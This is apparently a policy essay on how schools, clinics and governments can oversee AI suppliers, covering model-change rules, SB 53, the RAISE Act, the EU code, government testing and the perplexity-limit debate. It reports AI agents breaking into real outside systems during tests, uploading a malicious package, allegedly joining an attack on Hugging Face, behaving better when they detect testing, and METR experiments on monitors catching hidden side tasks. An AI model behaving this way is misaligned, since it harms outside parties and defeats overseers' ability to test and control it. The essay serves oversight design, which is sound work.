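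Each change of model weakens the evidence behind the rule. Suppose an AI product handles 1,000 prescriptions between one model and the next, and doctors find no dangerous mistakes in any of them. They can be fairly confident that the true rate of dangerous mistakes is below about one in 330. When the supplier changes the model, the count starts again at zero. The pilot could run for three years and cover 12,000 prescriptions without showing that the current version's rate is any lower than that, unless somebody has evidence that the versions behave alike.

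A usage rule would work better if it expired when the supplier changed the model rather than on a fixed date, because the model may change the week after a renewal. The public body could keep a private set of test cases, run them on each new version before the switch, and let the old rule continue only if the results were at least as good as the previous version's. The test cases have to stay private because a supplier that has seen them can tune its product to them.

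Officials would also need the old version for comparison, but it may no longer be available. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A contract could require the supplier to keep the previous version running for a month or two.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI device describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This is a kind of co-writing because the maker writes the plan, but the agency can reject it before anything changes.

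Deciding which updates count is the hard part. A rule that expires with every small correction would discourage suppliers from fixing security faults quickly. If only "material" changes count, as in GSA's clause, the supplier usually judges its own changes. Officials could reduce this problem by asking suppliers to report every change and deciding themselves which to test.

### What outsiders can and can't learn

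In November OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, dating back to 2022, predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this calculation until the company released the numbers.

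METR has looked more closely at Anthropic, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers.

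METR could share its overall conclusions about risk and disclose both that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which findings depended on that evidence. This is better than disclosing nothing, but readers still have to take the conclusions on trust. METR is also not a fully independent evaluator, because Anthropic decides whether to give it access.

An official who writes rules for refills doesn't need most of this information. She needs to know how often the product makes a dangerous mistake with her patients, and she can learn this by testing it. The missing information matters more when she plans for next year's product, because the supplier may already be using a stronger model internally. An official who knows less has more reason to let the supplier write the rule, as the advice models predict, but she is also less able to check it.

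### Systems that work for hours alone

Most usage rules in schools and clinics assume that a person reviews the AI's output. The TeachAI guidance asks people to review AI output before they use it, and Utah's draft law would require a clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient. These rules can work when the output is a single letter or prescription. If a system takes thousands of small steps overnight, a person can review the result but not the steps.

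A clinic might let an AI agent clear 400 refill requests overnight and have a doctor check a random 20 of them (5%) the next morning. If the agent made the same mistake in eight cases, the doctor's sample has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them, and the pharmacy may have already filled all 400 requests.

Rules for such systems have to take effect before the task starts or while it runs. They can limit which records the agent may open, how much it may spend and how many prescriptions it may send before a person has to approve more. They can also require a log that the agent cannot edit. The schools standard has one rule of this type, which keeps features that act outside Microsoft's own systems off by default. These limits depend much less on human attention than a duty to review does, though an agent that is good at hacking may get around them.

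Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

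Anthropic holds the logs, decided what counted as an incident and assessed its own models' behaviour. The assessment is unflattering, which is some reason to believe it. Still, nobody outside the company can search the logs for cases it missed, and outsiders would most want to check the finding about concealment. British government testers reported a separate incident, so the company isn't the only possible source, but testers can report only what happens in their own tests.

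A supplier may also be unaware of an incident involving its AI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part over roughly two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If OpenAI's account is right, a duty to report incidents would not have helped in those first few days, because the company did not yet know about the attack.

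### Checking compliance with the supplier's tools

AI suppliers increasingly provide the tools for checking their products along with the products themselves. OpenAI's education partnerships measure learning with OpenAI's own suite, and its Pentagon contract relies on filters that OpenAI runs. Public bodies accept this because such tools are expensive to build and the supplier's versions fit the product.

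The tools may work well, but a flaw in the supplier's understanding of its product will probably affect both the chatbot and its filters. If engineers never thought of a certain kind of harmful answer, they won't have trained the chatbot to avoid it or built a filter to catch it.

METR has tested whether one AI model can monitor another by giving agents a hidden side task alongside their main one and asking a second model to spot it. Success depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a government that wants to monitor a leading model may need another leading model, which only a few companies sell. METR also measured how much it helped the monitor to see the agent's reasoning. The government could buy the monitor from a competitor of its supplier, but the supplier would still have to provide access to that reasoning.

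According to METR's report, AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and can behave better as a result. A school that tests a chatbot with 50 obviously artificial questions may therefore learn little about how it behaves with a lonely 13-year-old. Cases from real use are better evidence, which is another reason for public bodies to control their own logs.

Governments can evaluate AI systems with tools that don't come from the supplier. The UK's AI Security Institute developed Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations, which METR describes as widely adopted. A state health department could use Inspect with its own test cases, paying for little more than staff time and access to the model.

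### Laws that make a company follow its own document

California, New York and the European Union have each tried to oversee the most advanced models without writing detailed technical rules. Under all three systems, the company writes a safety document and the law makes it enforceable. These documents resemble Utah's Schedule B, which Doctronic wrote, but they cover a company's whole approach to severe risks rather than the use of one product.

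California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model of that size, they must also publish a report on it.

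No official approves the framework. If a company promises that outside biologists will test every new model, and a year later finds the tests slow and expensive, it can drop the promise as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can sue if the company breaks a promise still in force or makes a false statement about it, but not on the grounds that a promise is too weak. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

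Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Several of the largest companies had already voluntarily published frameworks of this kind, so the law added legal force more than new work. Legal force is useful because a company under pressure to release a model can no longer quietly ignore its own framework.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law, and she signed the bill in December. The sequence suggests that the companies influenced the change, though Hochul also had a public reason to want the two states' laws to match. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's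 and created an office to oversee the companies.

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials the most power. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the companies that build the models had separate meetings with the drafters, so the process was somewhere between a consultation and co-writing. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains binding duties in the EU's AI Act, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

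| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | The company, on topics listed in the law | The company, on similar topics | Experts wrote the code; each company writes its own framework under it |
| What officials can reject | Nothing in advance | Nothing in advance, though the new office can make rules | A framework or safeguards that fall short of the AI Act |
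| What they can enforce | Publication, truthfulness and the company's own promises; up to $1 million per violation | The same duties; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The AI Act's duties; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of a model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
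| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

The federal government has threatened the two state laws without removing them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override.

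SB 53 has a more immediate weakness in how it defines the models it covers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, those models fall outside the duty to publish a report before release. Anthropic may publish one anyway, but California could not require it to. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

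The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer counts in some circumstances, but Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. So if Claude broke into a real company's systems, California law would probably not require Anthropic to tell the state. The European code is more likely to cover such a case, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

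California's suit against OpenAI shows which of its powers the state considers stronger. The caption cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. In the complaint, however, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids, and California's unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

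### Government testing of new models

Two government bodies test leading models before release. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. The British one is the AI Security Institute. Neither can block a release or demand access, so both depend on companies agreeing to cooperate.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. The institutes choose the tests, which is an advantage over the arrangement in Utah, where Doctronic supplied the test cases. But the company chooses which version to hand over, when, and how much of the system the testers can see. Testers can learn far less from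 a week with a nearly finished chatbot than from a month with a version that has its safeguards switched off.

The right to publish is less clear, because neither side appears to have made the full agreements public. The British institute says it may publish selected results, with limits to protect commercial secrets and security. Much of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes trends across models instead of judging named products. This doesn't help a school choose a chatbot, though it makes sense for an institute that needs companies to keep cooperating.

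The American institute was far blunter about DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in a September 2025 evaluation that named the company's models and found them less secure than American ones. The institute needed no permission, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights. The Commerce Department had a political interest in the result, so the evaluation is not a good example of neutral testing. But it shows that officials can publish freely when their access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

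### Suppliers argue over a yardstick

A rule that expires when a model becomes more capable needs some measure of capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

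Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for completing tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

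Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data but objecting that loss doesn't capture the second stage. Kaplan's evidence came from OpenAI's models and from scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
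| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

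OpenAI and Anthropic both have a stake in which measure the limit uses, because both would be subject to it. Each measures its models' loss on private data, so nobody can compare their figures directly. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Kaplan's capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index. A company that knows its next model will do well on one measure could argue for basing the limit on the other, and a government without its own measurements wouldn't notice.

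Kaplan's objections are more credible because people without a leading model to sell have reached similar conclusions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier as a whole. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

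In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how to cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English text, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that, but they might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and his co-authors still support the proposal as a start, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of text for testing every company.

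The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan wants to track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors based inside the companies. Neither proposal has anyone with the authority to enforce it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's post doesn't settle where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

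### Closer cooperation or independent capacity

The best argument for working more closely with suppliers is that outsiders can't otherwise see what matters. METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed came from evidence inside Anthropic, and public testing could not have produced it. Cooperation can also help fix problems quickly. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

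Waiting for officials to catch up also has drawbacks. About 22 months passed between the start of drafting the European code and the date when the Commission could enforce the rules behind it. METR's time horizon grew from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in 20 months. A government that wrote no usage rules until it had its own experts would leave schools and clinics relying on the supplier's acceptable use policy.

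The case for independent public oversight capacity is that a government relying on voluntary access will have the least information when a company has something to lose, which is when the public most needs it. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold the rest, and a company facing a lawsuit will naturally be careful. But Anthropic also withheld most of the best evidence from METR, even though it was cooperating.

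Matching the suppliers' capacity would be expensive for governments. The British government committed an initial £100 million to its institute's predecessor in 2023, and few countries or states could commit as much. Testing one product for one use costs much less. Utah would need a private set of patient cases, some paid doctors and the right to run each new version of the product. Several states could share the cases, since diseases such as kidney disease are much the same from state to state.

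Funding doesn't guarantee access to the models, however, and under the voluntary agreements the company decides whether to give it. A public buyer can require access as a condition of the sale without a new law. GSA's clause already reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and the agency could add a similar right to test whether they are safe for their intended use.
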